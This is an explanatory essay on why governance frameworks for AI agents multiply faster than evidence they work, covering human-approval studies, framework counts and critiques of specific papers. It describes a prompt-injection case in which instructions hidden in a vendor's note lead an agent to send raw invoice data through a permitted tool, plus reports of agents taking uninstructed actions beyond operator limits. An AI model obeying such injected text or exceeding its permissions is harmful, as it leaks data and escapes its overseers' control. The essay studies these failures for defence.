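# Why agent governance frameworks multiply faster than evidence that any of them works

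## What agent governance frameworks are and what it would mean for one to work

A governance framework for AI agents is a document that sets out how an organisation should direct, limit and check AI systems that act on its behalf. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan steps and act through tools, such as an email account, a database or a payment service, with limited human supervision. Since 2025, researchers, consultancies, software vendors and public bodies have published many of these frameworks.

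A small team can draft an agent governance framework in weeks, and revisions are quick too. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework for agents on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. By 20 May, IMDA had received feedback from more than 60 companies and released version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

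Showing that a framework works takes longer than writing one. Someone has to compare organisations that follow it with organisations that don't (or one organisation before and after adopting it), decide what counts as an accident, and wait for enough accidents to happen. An author can publish a framework before anyone does this. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (June 2026) presented the AgentBound framework with a benchmark design and the sentence "Empirical results will be reported in a future release." Frameworks therefore accumulate faster than evidence that they work, and the gap is hard to see because people use both "framework" and "works" loosely.

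### What agents add to the problem

The term "agent" has no settled definition, as IMDA concedes, though most definitions include planning, decision-making and action over several steps. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* separates AI agents from "agentic AI", which it describes as several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it over long periods with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes a standard for agents, uses a somewhat broader definition. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, also includes the prompts, permissions, memory and human overseers in the "agentic system". AIUC's reason is that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a company has the configured system under control.

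A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only when a person acts on it, whereas an agent acts on its own wrong answers. The damage depends on two things that IMDA distinguishes: the range of actions open to the agent, which its tools and permissions determine, and its autonomy, or how far it chooses its own steps. An agent can corrupt a customer database, for example, only if someone has given it write access. Chains of agents make things worse because one agent's error becomes the next one's input. In IMDA's example, a made-up inventory figure early in a supply chain leads later steps to reorder far too much or too little.

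Sequences of actions pose another problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. The action is forbidden only because of the file's history, so a check that considers one action at a time will miss it.

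### The kinds of document

*Mind the Gap* (2026), a legal analysis, examines several "frameworks": the EU AI Act, an OECD recommendation, guidance from regulators in several countries, and an academic proposal for AI that follows treaties. Only some of these bind companies, and following them involves quite different work.

The least specific kind of framework is the principles document, which lists values such as fairness and transparency, usually without procedures. The OECD AI Principles are the standard example. A risk-management framework adds a process. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts the work into four functions (govern, map, measure, manage), and companies follow it voluntarily. A control list is more concrete still and names particular measures to put in place. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) reduces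 154 obligations from the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 to twelve controls for AI in transport systems. It does this with a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another.

Maturity models and readiness assessments grade the organisation. A maturity model assigns it a level based on the practices it shows. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports that Hussein and colleagues reviewed 35 governance frameworks and then proposed their own maturity model. A readiness assessment is a questionnaire or score meant to show whether an organisation is prepared to adopt AI or agents, or to pass a later check. The security vendor Mindgard offers one in *AIUC-1 Explained* for companies considering AIUC's standard.

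That standard, AIUC-1, is certifiable, meaning that it consists of requirements an outside auditor can check. According to *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British standards body BSI audits a company's policies, processes and operational controls against the standard, and the scheme also includes adversarial testing. Certification is a form of assurance, which is giving others grounds for confidence that a system or organisation meets stated requirements.

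Some publishers have moved from documents to software. The policy engine described in Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) checks each action against written rules before it runs, so unlike a document, it can block the action. Microsoft reports that the code has more than 9,500 tests and covers all ten risks on a list published in December 2025 by OWASP, a software-security organisation. The tests can show whether the code does what its developers intended, but not whether a company that installs it ends up with fewer bad actions.

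### A ladder of evidence

Butt and colleagues describe three levels of evidence for a governance framework. The first, internal verification, tests whether the framework is internally consistent. Their software follows every link from obligation to control to supporting record and looks for breaks. It found none, which they say confirms the encoding but doesn't show whether experts would agree with the links. The second, scenario demonstration, tests whether the framework behaves as designed across different cases. They ran four transport deployments through the software, and in the three-tier ones (vehicle, roadside and cloud) the controls covered an average of 91.7% of the listed obligations. They wrote all four scenarios themselves, and no transport operator supplied data or reviewed the scenarios. The third, external validation, would require independent experts, practitioner audits or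 live use, and they say they did not do it.

One of their side results shows how little the lower levels can settle. When they regrouped the same obligations into 36 controls, each control drew on only one source, and the structural measures detected this defect. When they regrouped them into eight, no structural measure could distinguish the result from the published version with twelve. Such checks can identify a badly built framework but are of little use for choosing between two well-structured ones.

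External validation, as Butt and colleagues define it, bundles together things that prove rather different amounts. Splitting it up, and adding a comparison of results at the top, gives six rungs:

1. Internal consistency: the parts fit together without gaps or contradictions.
2. Demonstration on invented scenarios: the authors apply the framework to cases they made up.
3. Expert review: people outside the author team judge whether it is sensible and complete.
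4. Agreement between independent assessors: several people apply it separately to the same system and reach the same result.
5. Use in a real organisation: the framework shapes actual decisions, and somebody records what happens.
6. Comparison of outcomes: somebody measures errors, incidents or harm with the framework and without it.

Agreement has a standard measure, Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two assessors would produce by luck:

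$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two coders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Butt and colleagues plan to have two practitioners code 30 obligations and hope for a kappa of at least 0.70. If the practitioners would agree half the time by chance, they would need to agree on at least 85% of the obligations to reach that target.

### One rule, tested six ways

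One rule in agent governance is that a person must approve an agent's consequential actions before they happen. IMDA recommends this for high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making payments. AIUC-1 lists human approval for sensitive actions as a supplemental control, and Microsoft builds approval workflows into its toolkit.

A consistency check would cover whether the text defines "consequential", whether every consequential action has an approver, and what happens when the approver is away. (IMDA's answer to the last question is to block the action by default.) Passing the check shows that the rule is complete on paper.

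An author might invent a scenario in which an agent is about to delete a customer database, the rule triggers, and a manager refuses. This shows that the rule would trigger at the right moment, but not that a real manager would refuse, because the author chose that outcome. In the invoice case, the rule also triggers at the right moment, but the person sees nothing odd and the data leaves.

Expert review can find missing cases and unworkable steps. After companies gave feedback, IMDA added advice on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. That probably improved the text, but at this stage reviewers can only offer opinions about whether people will stay alert after months of approving an agent's actions.

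Assessors could probably agree on which actions are consequential, since people can sort actions this way quite reliably, at least from a tool's description. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had three people independently label 120 agent tools by what the tools do, how sensitive the data is and whether the effects reach other people. Their agreement was about 0.9 on chance-corrected scales where 1 is perfect. This agreement doesn't show that asking a person about consequential actions prevents harm.

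When a real organisation uses a framework, most of the records this produces are process measures, which count governance activity rather than its results. An auditor can confirm that a permission prompt appears and that somebody clicked on it. IMDA suggests tracking how often people override the agent and how long they take to respond, and treats a low override rate or very short response times as possible signs of rubber-stamping. But these numbers can be interpreted in more than one way. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all the requests may have been harmless, or users may have approved them without reading them. Anthropic thinks both explanations are partly true. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, similarly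 suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

Records of failures are more informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents' file problems and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105 cases, approval was automatic, in some because users had turned on a mode that allows every action without asking. The reports show how the rule fails in practice, but they can't give a failure rate, because cases where an approver stopped a bad deletion are unlikely to be among them.

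Testing whether the rule prevents harm requires comparing outcomes. In Yan's preregistered study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the task they had set. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Another group first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, which is close to what the frameworks recommend. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that got through. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, so anyone tracking the burden on users would have recorded an improvement. The simulation lasted eleven minutes, with no real money or data at stake, and some of the standing-rules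 group joined after random assignment had ended, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The design of the approval screen may matter more than the wording of the rule that requires approval. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests, with four different displays. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, and 24.2% with a display that quoted the user's original instruction and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps. The study is small and exploratory, but a framework that requires only human approval would allow either display.

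Human approvers look worse in Anthropic's figures. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer approval prompts. The real sessions are also weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody assigned users to an approval mode, so riskier work could have ended up under manual approval.

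Each of the three comparisons tests a single control in a particular form. A framework contains dozens of controls, and good results for one would not carry over to the rest.

### What "works" can mean

Most readers will assume that a framework works if it leads to fewer incidents, and showing that requires comparing outcomes. Publishers and users of frameworks often care about something else, which requires different evidence.

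Some frameworks are meant to improve task results. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) examines whether governance scaffolding changes an agent's rate of success, which also requires a comparison but measures different outcomes. Improving safety and improving task results can conflict. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the fuller display more than halved unsafe approvals, but the median decision took 33.2 seconds, compared with 16.3 for the conventional prompt, and people approved fewer of the legitimate requests (85.8%, down from 91.7%). A manager with a backlog might not consider that a success, even though a safety team would.

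Others want legal compliance, where the test is whether a regulator, auditor or court accepts what the organisation has done. Coverage figures don't measure this, though they are easily mistaken for it. Butt and colleagues warn that their 91.7% is the share of obligations with a matching control, and that it gives a binding duty under the EU AI Act the same weight as a voluntary NIST item. Compliance depends on how well the organisation carries out the controls.

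Some frameworks mainly supply a shared vocabulary. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil define one five-level scale for what an agent can do and another for what an organisation permits it to do, so a very capable agent can have a low permission level. They illustrate the scales with one deployed data-engineering agent. They want different reviewers to reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, so the right test is whether independent assessors agree, which is relatively easy to check. If engineers, lawyers and risk staff keep assigning the same agent to the same level, the vocabulary works, even if the number of incidents doesn't change.

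## How many frameworks there are and who publishes them

No one seems to have done a full count of agent governance frameworks. Several research teams have counted related items, such as papers about governing agents or tools for trustworthy AI, and their totals range from 21 to 1,659. Because the teams counted different things, combining their totals wouldn't give the number of frameworks.

### What the partial counts cover

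Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, come closest. They searched five repositories, including Google Scholar and SSRN, for work published from 2020 to 2025, using phrases such as "agentic AI governance". The search returned over 3,000 papers, of which 995 were about AI governance. They discarded 552 that dealt with autonomous devices such as drones and vehicles and 389 on other kinds of AI, which left 54. They then dropped 33 for lack of formal peer review and analysed the remaining 21.

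Sixteen of the 21 papers came out in 2025, so academic interest in the subject is recent. Some of the 21 aren't frameworks, including a technical survey, a law review article on liability and an argument that the word "agent" has lost its usefulness. The peer-review filter also misses some frameworks, because governments and companies don't usually send theirs to journals, and preprint authors post theirs before review.

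Raji and Bashir also write that Singapore's framework of January 2026 appears to be the only formal one devoted to agentic AI. This is true only if "formal" is defined narrowly. A month earlier, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) had introduced the ARC framework, which links the components, design and capabilities of an agentic system to risks and controls. Its appendix compares ARC with several other technical governance frameworks for agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026), also noted that a similar release had preceded Singapore's.

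*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger number, 1,659 records, which the team collected while developing a maturity model for individual agents. They ran 600 logged queries on 7 October 2026, mostly on arXiv and the research index OpenAlex. Most of the records concern how to evaluate agents, and the team's keyword classifier put a governance paper in the top tier of relevance only if it also contained an evaluation term. The collection isn't exhaustive either, because only 237 of the 600 queries reached saturation, which the team defined as fewer than 15% of a query's results being new.

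Their hand-checked table of maturity, readiness, assurance and governance documents is more useful here than the total. It classes eight items as governance frameworks, but only three are specifically about agents: AURA, which scores the risk of an agent's action in context; AGENTSAFE; and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The other five, which apply to AI more generally, are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, its companion for generative AI, two ISO standards and the EU AI Act. A count of governance frameworks based on this table could be eight or three, depending on whether it includes the general ones.

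Reviews of AI governance as a whole have the same problem. *Responsible AI* (2026) started from 3,003 records in six databases, had 2,341 after removing duplicates, and kept 88 studies. Raji and Bashir started from roughly the same number and kept 21. The first count in such a review depends mostly on the search terms and the last on the filters, so neither measures how many frameworks an organisation could use.

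The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is a directory to which anyone can submit a tool, and an automated process adds popular software projects from GitHub. The OECD counts "almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy" as a tool, from program code to staff workshops. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) found 938 entries in the catalogue on 17 July 2025. Only 24 were trust or quality marks, which are labels that certify an AI system or its maker.

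In August 2026 the OECD's list ranged from a Colombian web application that scores an organisation's AI governance maturity and a toolkit for deciding when to release an agent to software that looks for anomalies in water use. The Australian government's GovAI platform appeared twice, once as an educational tool and once as a technical one. The OECD removes entries that nobody has updated for two years, so the total could fall even while people were writing more frameworks.

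*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) reports that at least 74 AI risk taxonomies now exist. The figure comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers extracted risks from 74 regulations, corporate policies and academic taxonomies. These classify the risks of AI in general, and many don't mention agents. A list of risks also doesn't necessarily tell an organisation what to do about them.

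### Public bodies

Singapore's government has been the most active in this area. Its Cyber Security Agency issued an addendum to its guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2025, Computer Weekly reported. On 22 January 2026 the digital ministry, MDDI, launched the IMDA framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for enterprises deploying agents, and says it builds on a general AI framework from 2020. Under the framework, organisations should limit what their agents can do, make people accountable for them, add technical controls, and inform and train end users.

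IMDA's revision of 20 May kept these four parts. It added material on risks from several agents interacting, on agents bought from third parties, and on how particular companies had applied the framework, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and *Agentic AI* on the legal blog Inside Global Tech. AAP's *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators to Accelerate Real-World Deployment* announces the revision alongside a white paper on government use of agents that Google prepared with IMDA and two other Singapore agencies.

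The United States started with a programme rather than a framework. On 17 February 2026, in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST set out three areas of work: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. It asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agent identity by 2 April, and promised guidelines in the following months. The programme's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), describes the guidelines as voluntary. At launch the initiative contained nothing a company could follow, though it often appears in lists of agent governance frameworks.

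More usable material came in October, when NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices deal with what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. The agencies advise organisations to prepare for such incidents, monitor for them, preserve evidence, shut the activity down, verify containment before restarting the agent, and notify the government. They say the practices may also suit companies that only deploy such agents.

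On 27 October, NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second blog post in a series on identifying agents and controlling their access. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, with a new index for attacks on agents. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December.

A keyword search could easily miss the American documents because the October practices and the November draft use "super intelligence", or SI, where most publishers write "AI". The three agencies' "SI agent" is essentially an AI agent. The NIST centre behind the February initiative has also changed its name, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A researcher who repeated Raji and Bashir's search, with its three phrases built around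 "agentic AI", might conclude that American agencies had stopped publishing on the subject.

Data-protection authorities are also publishing on AI agents. Inside Global Tech reports that France's CNIL has published a note on agentic AI and data protection. A note like this doesn't set up a governance process, but a company with customers in France would be unwise to ignore it.

### Security groups, certifiers, vendors and individual authors

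Security organisations published their own guidance at about the same time as Singapore. In December 2025, OWASP released a list of agent risks to accompany its existing list for language models. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite the agent list with "2026" in its title, whereas Naik and colleagues date it to 2025, so a count by year could put it in either. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, instead wrote an agentic profile of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A profile adapts a general framework to one kind of use and keeps most of its structure.

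AIUC-1 belongs to the same wave. Galdon Clavell and colleagues group it with the EU AI Act under "compliance" because it is certifiable. That grouping makes sense for an auditor planning an assessment, but it could mislead a general reader, since companies have to obey the EU AI Act, while AIUC-1 certification is voluntary.

Vendors often publish more than one resource. Besides its governance toolkit, Microsoft has an adoption maturity model for agentic AI, which Naik and colleagues class under organisational readiness rather than governance frameworks. IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks, has an agentic category, and IBM links the catalogue to open-source compliance software.

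Practitioner groups mostly publish grading schemes. SANS, a security-training organisation, has a maturity model for AI security, and TDWI, a data-management research and training organisation, has a readiness assessment. MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for benchmarks, has a prototype scale that grades agent products by how well they perform on each task they support.

The rest come from small teams and individuals. The table by Naik and colleagues includes a six-level model of how well a codebase supports AI-assisted development, based on one practitioner's report of four months' experience. It also includes AI-ZTMM, a maturity model for an organisation's control over the agents it runs, which takes its four levels from a CISA model for network security.

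Consultancies and audit firms are the hardest group to count. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, of the audit firm Eticas, report that most practitioner methods are unpublished because specialist firms treat them as proprietary. Eticas publishes 32 of its 70 subcategories of risk and keeps most of its testing methods private. Even a complete count of public documents would therefore miss frameworks that clients pay for, some of which may influence decisions more than a typical preprint does.

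### When coverage of agents began

The Eticas paper has the most systematic comparison of dates. The firm's auditors compared 18 frameworks by hand with the eight risk categories that Eticas has made public. For each category, they recorded whether a framework had a close match for something in it, only a weaker match, or none. Twelve frameworks had a close match for bias and fairness, and five had one for agentic AI. The EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework had weaker matches for agentic AI, and the other eleven had none.

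Galdon Clavell and colleagues then compared publication dates with the spread of agents. They found that governments and standards bodies had finalised every binding framework in the set before or while companies began deploying agents. The EU AI Act, for example, entered into force in August 2024, and the Council of Europe opened its AI treaty for signature that September. The frameworks that cover agents directly are AIUC-1 and documents from OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and IBM, all from 2025 or later. The researchers argue that this happened because laws and formal standards take years to negotiate, while agents went from novelty to common deployment in about eighteen months.

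The broad pattern is believable, but the cut-off at 2025 is a little too neat. Their own coverage table also gives a close match on agentic AI to AIR 2024, a taxonomy that its authors extracted from government regulations and corporate policies in 2024. The claim about dates leaves it out. A late date doesn't guarantee coverage either. Version 2.0 of a safety framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, appeared in September 2025 and has no match for agentic AI in the table. (Eticas mapped that framework only at a coarse level because it organises risks differently, so something may be there that the mapping missed.)

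Eticas also chose the 18 frameworks and did the matching. It sells audits, so a gap in official coverage is good for its business. It describes the mappings as tentative and subject to revision. This doesn't make the timeline wrong, and anyone can check the dates, but another firm that chose different frameworks would get different counts.

A missing match doesn't exempt an agent from the EU AI Act's general duties on matters such as accuracy and cybersecurity. Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that an assessment of an agent under the Act will be partial and that auditors should supplement it with the newer agent documents.

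### How the definition changes the count

According to Eticas, regulators who want to close the gap can amend an existing framework, issue guidance on how to interpret it, or write a new one. A company might end up with much the same duties in each case, though the number of "frameworks" would be quite different.

Seven of the items described above came from public bodies in Singapore and the United States between October 2025 and November 2026: the Singapore security addendum, the two versions of IMDA's framework, NIST's initiative, the set of ten incident practices, the blog post on agent identity and the draft taxonomy of attacks. There may well be others. Even within this list, the number of frameworks ranges from zero to seven, depending on what counts as a framework.

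| Counting rule, each added to the ones above it | What remains | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Count every publication | All seven items | 7 |
| Leave out programmes and blog posts | The addendum, both IMDA versions, the incident practices and the attack taxonomy | 5 |
| Treat a revision as the same framework | The addendum, IMDA's framework, the incident practices and the attack taxonomy | 4 |
| Leave out supplements to older documents and new editions of them | IMDA's framework and the incident practices | 2 |
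| Leave out anything that openly builds on an earlier framework | Nothing | 0 |

The last rule is strict but has some basis, since MDDI says that Singapore's framework builds on the one from 2020, and NIST, NSA and CISA tie their practices to particular controls in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The best rule depends on the purpose of the count. A revision should count as the same framework when the question is whether frameworks change what companies do, because a company that follows version 1.5 is following only one framework. For a compliance officer who has to read everything, seven is closer to the right count.

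How a database records documents also affects the count, and its users may not notice. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert has separate entries for *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (Version 1.0)* (2026) and *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). This suits a log of policy events, but anyone who counted the entries would credit Singapore with two frameworks instead of one. The tracker also marks the January version as "adopted", whereas Davis Wright Tremaine called the same text a draft and MDDI calls it a living document. Whether a census limited to final documents includes it could depend on which description the researcher read.

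Profiles and crosswalks cause another kind of double counting. Three of the 18 frameworks in the Eticas comparison are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and two profiles of it, NIST's for generative AI and the Cloud Security Alliance's for agentic AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository counts as one framework, although its compilers drew on 74 other documents. The comparison also covers IBM's AI Risk Atlas, whose accompanying software now includes the Eticas taxonomy as an outside resource. A reader who followed the references from one to the other might mistake this for independent agreement.

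## Why frameworks are cheap to write and rewarded

An author can write a governance framework using only public documents, and many framework papers follow a similar recipe. The author points to a gap in existing frameworks, summarises those frameworks, and sorts the material into named pillars or levels. The author often adds a score and a crosswalk to better-known standards, then leaves validation to future work. Not every paper has all of these parts (the transport framework by Butt and colleagues is mostly a crosswalk), but none of the parts requires access to an agent.

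### The recipe in The Moral Check

*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) uses every part of the recipe. Its framework, SAGE-X, applies to advanced AI in general and includes agents as one of six kinds of actor.

They start from the "pacing problem", which is that AI develops faster than institutions can oversee it. They also call the research itself "procedurally mature but scientifically immature". Hundreds of frameworks exist, they argue, but hardly anyone has tested one in advance, shown that it reduces harm, or followed it over time. The complaint is reasonable, and it makes the rest of their paper a good test case.

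*The Moral Check* synthesizes 130 studies found by searching five databases for work from 2017 to January 2026. It excluded 118 papers as "conceptual blueprints lacking empirical validation" and also ruled out self-published preprints without peer review. The paper is itself a preprint and reports no trial of its own framework, SAGE-X, so it would fail both tests.

The review's numbers are also hard to reconcile. In the text, removing duplicates cuts 4,286 records to 2,914, and a first screening cuts those to 518. In the table of searches, the databases returned only 589 records, of which 518 were unique. It is therefore unclear whether 518 is the number of papers before or after screening. There are also two explanations for the 388 papers excluded at the last stage. One is that they were the wrong kind of paper, such as essays and vendor white papers. The other is that they scored too low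 for quality, since the two lower quality tiers contain 286 and 102 papers, which also total 388. Both can be true only if the unsuitable papers were exactly the ones that scored too low. These discrepancies don't prove the conclusions wrong, but a peer reviewer would probably ask about them.

Next come the names. SAGE-X has four pillars (one is "Ruthless Trade-offs"), four gates, three tiers and five required documents. Then there is a score, the Moral Check Index:

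$$\text{MCI} = G \times (0.35\,S_1 + 0.35\,S_2 + 0.30\,S_3)$$

Here $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are marks out of 100 for foresight, for justifying design choices, and for monitoring after release. $G$ is 0 if the system broke any critical safety limit during testing and 1 otherwise. A company may release the system only if the index is at least 80. In the worked example the marks are 82, 88 and 79, which give an index of 83.2, so the system passes. Amin and colleagues don't name a real system behind these marks.

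They say the index makes it impossible to trade a weakness in safety against strengths elsewhere. That is true of $G$, because a zero there wipes out everything else. It isn't true of the other three marks. In their own example, monitoring scores below 80 and the 88 for justification makes up for it. (Each mark has a minimum, 75 in the example, so there is a limit to the trading.)

The foresight mark has a bigger problem. To pass, a team has to forecast hazards with a Brier score of 0.25 or less:

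$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

In this formula, $f_i$ is the probability the team gave to hazard $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the hazard occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. But a team that answers "50%" to every question scores exactly 0.25 and passes. If one hazard in twenty occurs, a team that always answers "0%" scores 0.05, which looks excellent even though the team missed every hazard that occurred.

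The maturity model uses an index score to assign an organisation one of five levels, from "Reactive Chaos" to "Dynamic Synchrony". But the index describes a single AI model, so a company with two models could be at two levels at once. Level 4 covers scores from 61 to 85 and is labelled "passed", but release requires 80, so a company with a score of 70 would have passed without being allowed to release anything. The minimum mark for justification is 80 in one table and 75 in another, so whether a company with 77 passes depends on the table used.

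These are failures of internal consistency, the most basic level of evidence. A careful reader can find them without fieldwork, and an author could have fixed them just as easily.

In their crosswalk, Amin and colleagues match five layers of their framework, SAGE-X, to existing rules in healthcare, finance, energy and public administration, such as the US classes for medical devices and the EU AI Act. This makes SAGE-X look familiar to people who already follow those rules, but it doesn't show that following SAGE-X would satisfy any of them.

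The paper closes by calling for matched field studies that compare incidents and harm to users in systems with and without these gates. This is the right test, and the paper criticizes everyone else for not running it, but doesn't run it either. The limitations section covers the choice of weights, the limits of adversarial testing and the burden on small companies, but doesn't mention the lack of a trial.

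### A correlation with no coefficient

The most quotable claim in *The Moral Check* is that governance paperwork has a "near-zero correlation" with safety outcomes. If someone had measured this, it would be one of the most important findings in the field, because it would suggest that companies could stop most of their AI documentation without becoming less safe.

A correlation coefficient is a number, and the usual one is Pearson's:

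$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

For this claim, $x_i$ would be the amount of paperwork at organisation $i$ and $y_i$ some measure of its safety, such as incidents per year. Computing $r$ requires both measures for the same organisations. Amin and colleagues give no coefficient, no number of organisations and no definition of either measure, and their list of supplementary files doesn't mention such an analysis. Just before the claim, they write that most of the literature evaluates governance by process, for example by counting committee meetings. If so, most of their 130 studies contain no safety outcome to correlate with paperwork.

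They probably found that few studies connect the two. They come closer to saying this elsewhere in the paper, for instance when they write that standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 lack a causal link to harm reduction. For a company deciding whether to keep a certification programme, a measured correlation near zero would be a reason to consider dropping it, whereas a lack of studies is a reason to run a study. Two other figures in the discussion, a "76.5%" governance lag and a "71.4%" durability deficit, also have no visible calculation. None of the three figures should go into another paper as a measurement.

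### A framework that admits it is untested

Shariff (2026) followed much of the same pattern a month earlier in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, but was much more open about the missing test. The gap identified there is that companies record who may decide what in several places (job descriptions, policies, software permissions), and these records become inconsistent over time. A human employee who finds a contradiction uses judgement, but an agent may simply act on whatever permission the software gives it.

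Shariff's remedy is to describe each decision right with six elements: who acts, what they do, to what, in which setting, on what justification, and a "DNA-Coefficient", which scores the gap between authority on paper and authority in practice. The coefficient would be high if company policy let a regional director approve discounts but the director's boss usually made the decision. Shariff proposes estimating it by comparing decision logs with policy, mapping who communicates with whom, and interviewing staff. A separate check covers who controls the agent's design.

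None of these instruments has had a trial, as Shariff says in the introduction, methods section and conclusion. Shariff also calls the six-level maturity model "not an empirically validated instrument", and its boundaries should change once there are data on adoption. A pilot at one organisation is planned.

This candour keeps readers from mistaking the framework for a finding, but it adds no evidence and takes little effort. Shariff can admit in one sentence that nobody has tested the framework and still publish it with six levels and a prediction, unsupported by any survey, that most companies are at the bottom two. The levels also depend on the paper's own inventions. A company reaches level 3 by producing a DNA-Coefficient, so one with excellent control over its agents but no interest in this score could not get past level 2.

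### Preprints and the arXiv rule

Both papers appeared on arXiv, the largest preprint server, where volunteer moderators check submissions lightly, without peer review. A preprint gives its author a date, a permanent link and a CV entry, usually within days.

Language models have made frameworks even easier to write. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, told Singh (2025) that his son once asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it produced a complete paper with figures and references but no technical content, plus instructions for submitting it to arXiv. Ginsparg said that rejections had climbed since 2023, mainly because of new submitters, and that some people were padding their CVs with empty surveys. Moderators can no longer treat competent prose as a rough sign of competent work. Framework papers seem especially hard to screen, because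 they often contain no experiment that a moderator could question.

On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section tightened its practice on review articles and position papers. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that these must now be peer reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before they are submitted to arXiv. 404 Media quoted arXiv as saying that it was receiving hundreds of reviews every month, that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies", and that language models had made them easy to produce quickly. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule.

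It didn't publish figures to support this. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) looked for such figures. They had a language model sort arXiv papers into reviews (including position papers) and everything else, based on their titles and abstracts. On 140 papers they had labelled by hand, the model scored 92% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed reviews and false alarms.

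They then used two detectors of AI-written text. Alpha estimates the share of AI-written papers in a group, without identifying which they are, by measuring adjectives that language models overuse. Pangram, a commercial product, classifies each paper separately, and Elazar and Antoniak counted even papers it labeled "possibly AI" as AI-written.

To see how often the detectors raised false alarms, they ran both on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none. Alpha put the AI-written share at 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers, so without a correction it would have made reviews look worse than they were. They adjusted its estimates with a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect screening tests:

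$$p_{\text{adj}} = \frac{p - f}{1 - f}$$

where $p$ is the detector's raw estimate and $f$ is its false positive rate. A raw estimate of 40% for reviews becomes (0.40 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131), or about 31%. The formula in this form assumes that Alpha never misses AI-written text. If it does miss some, the true share is higher.
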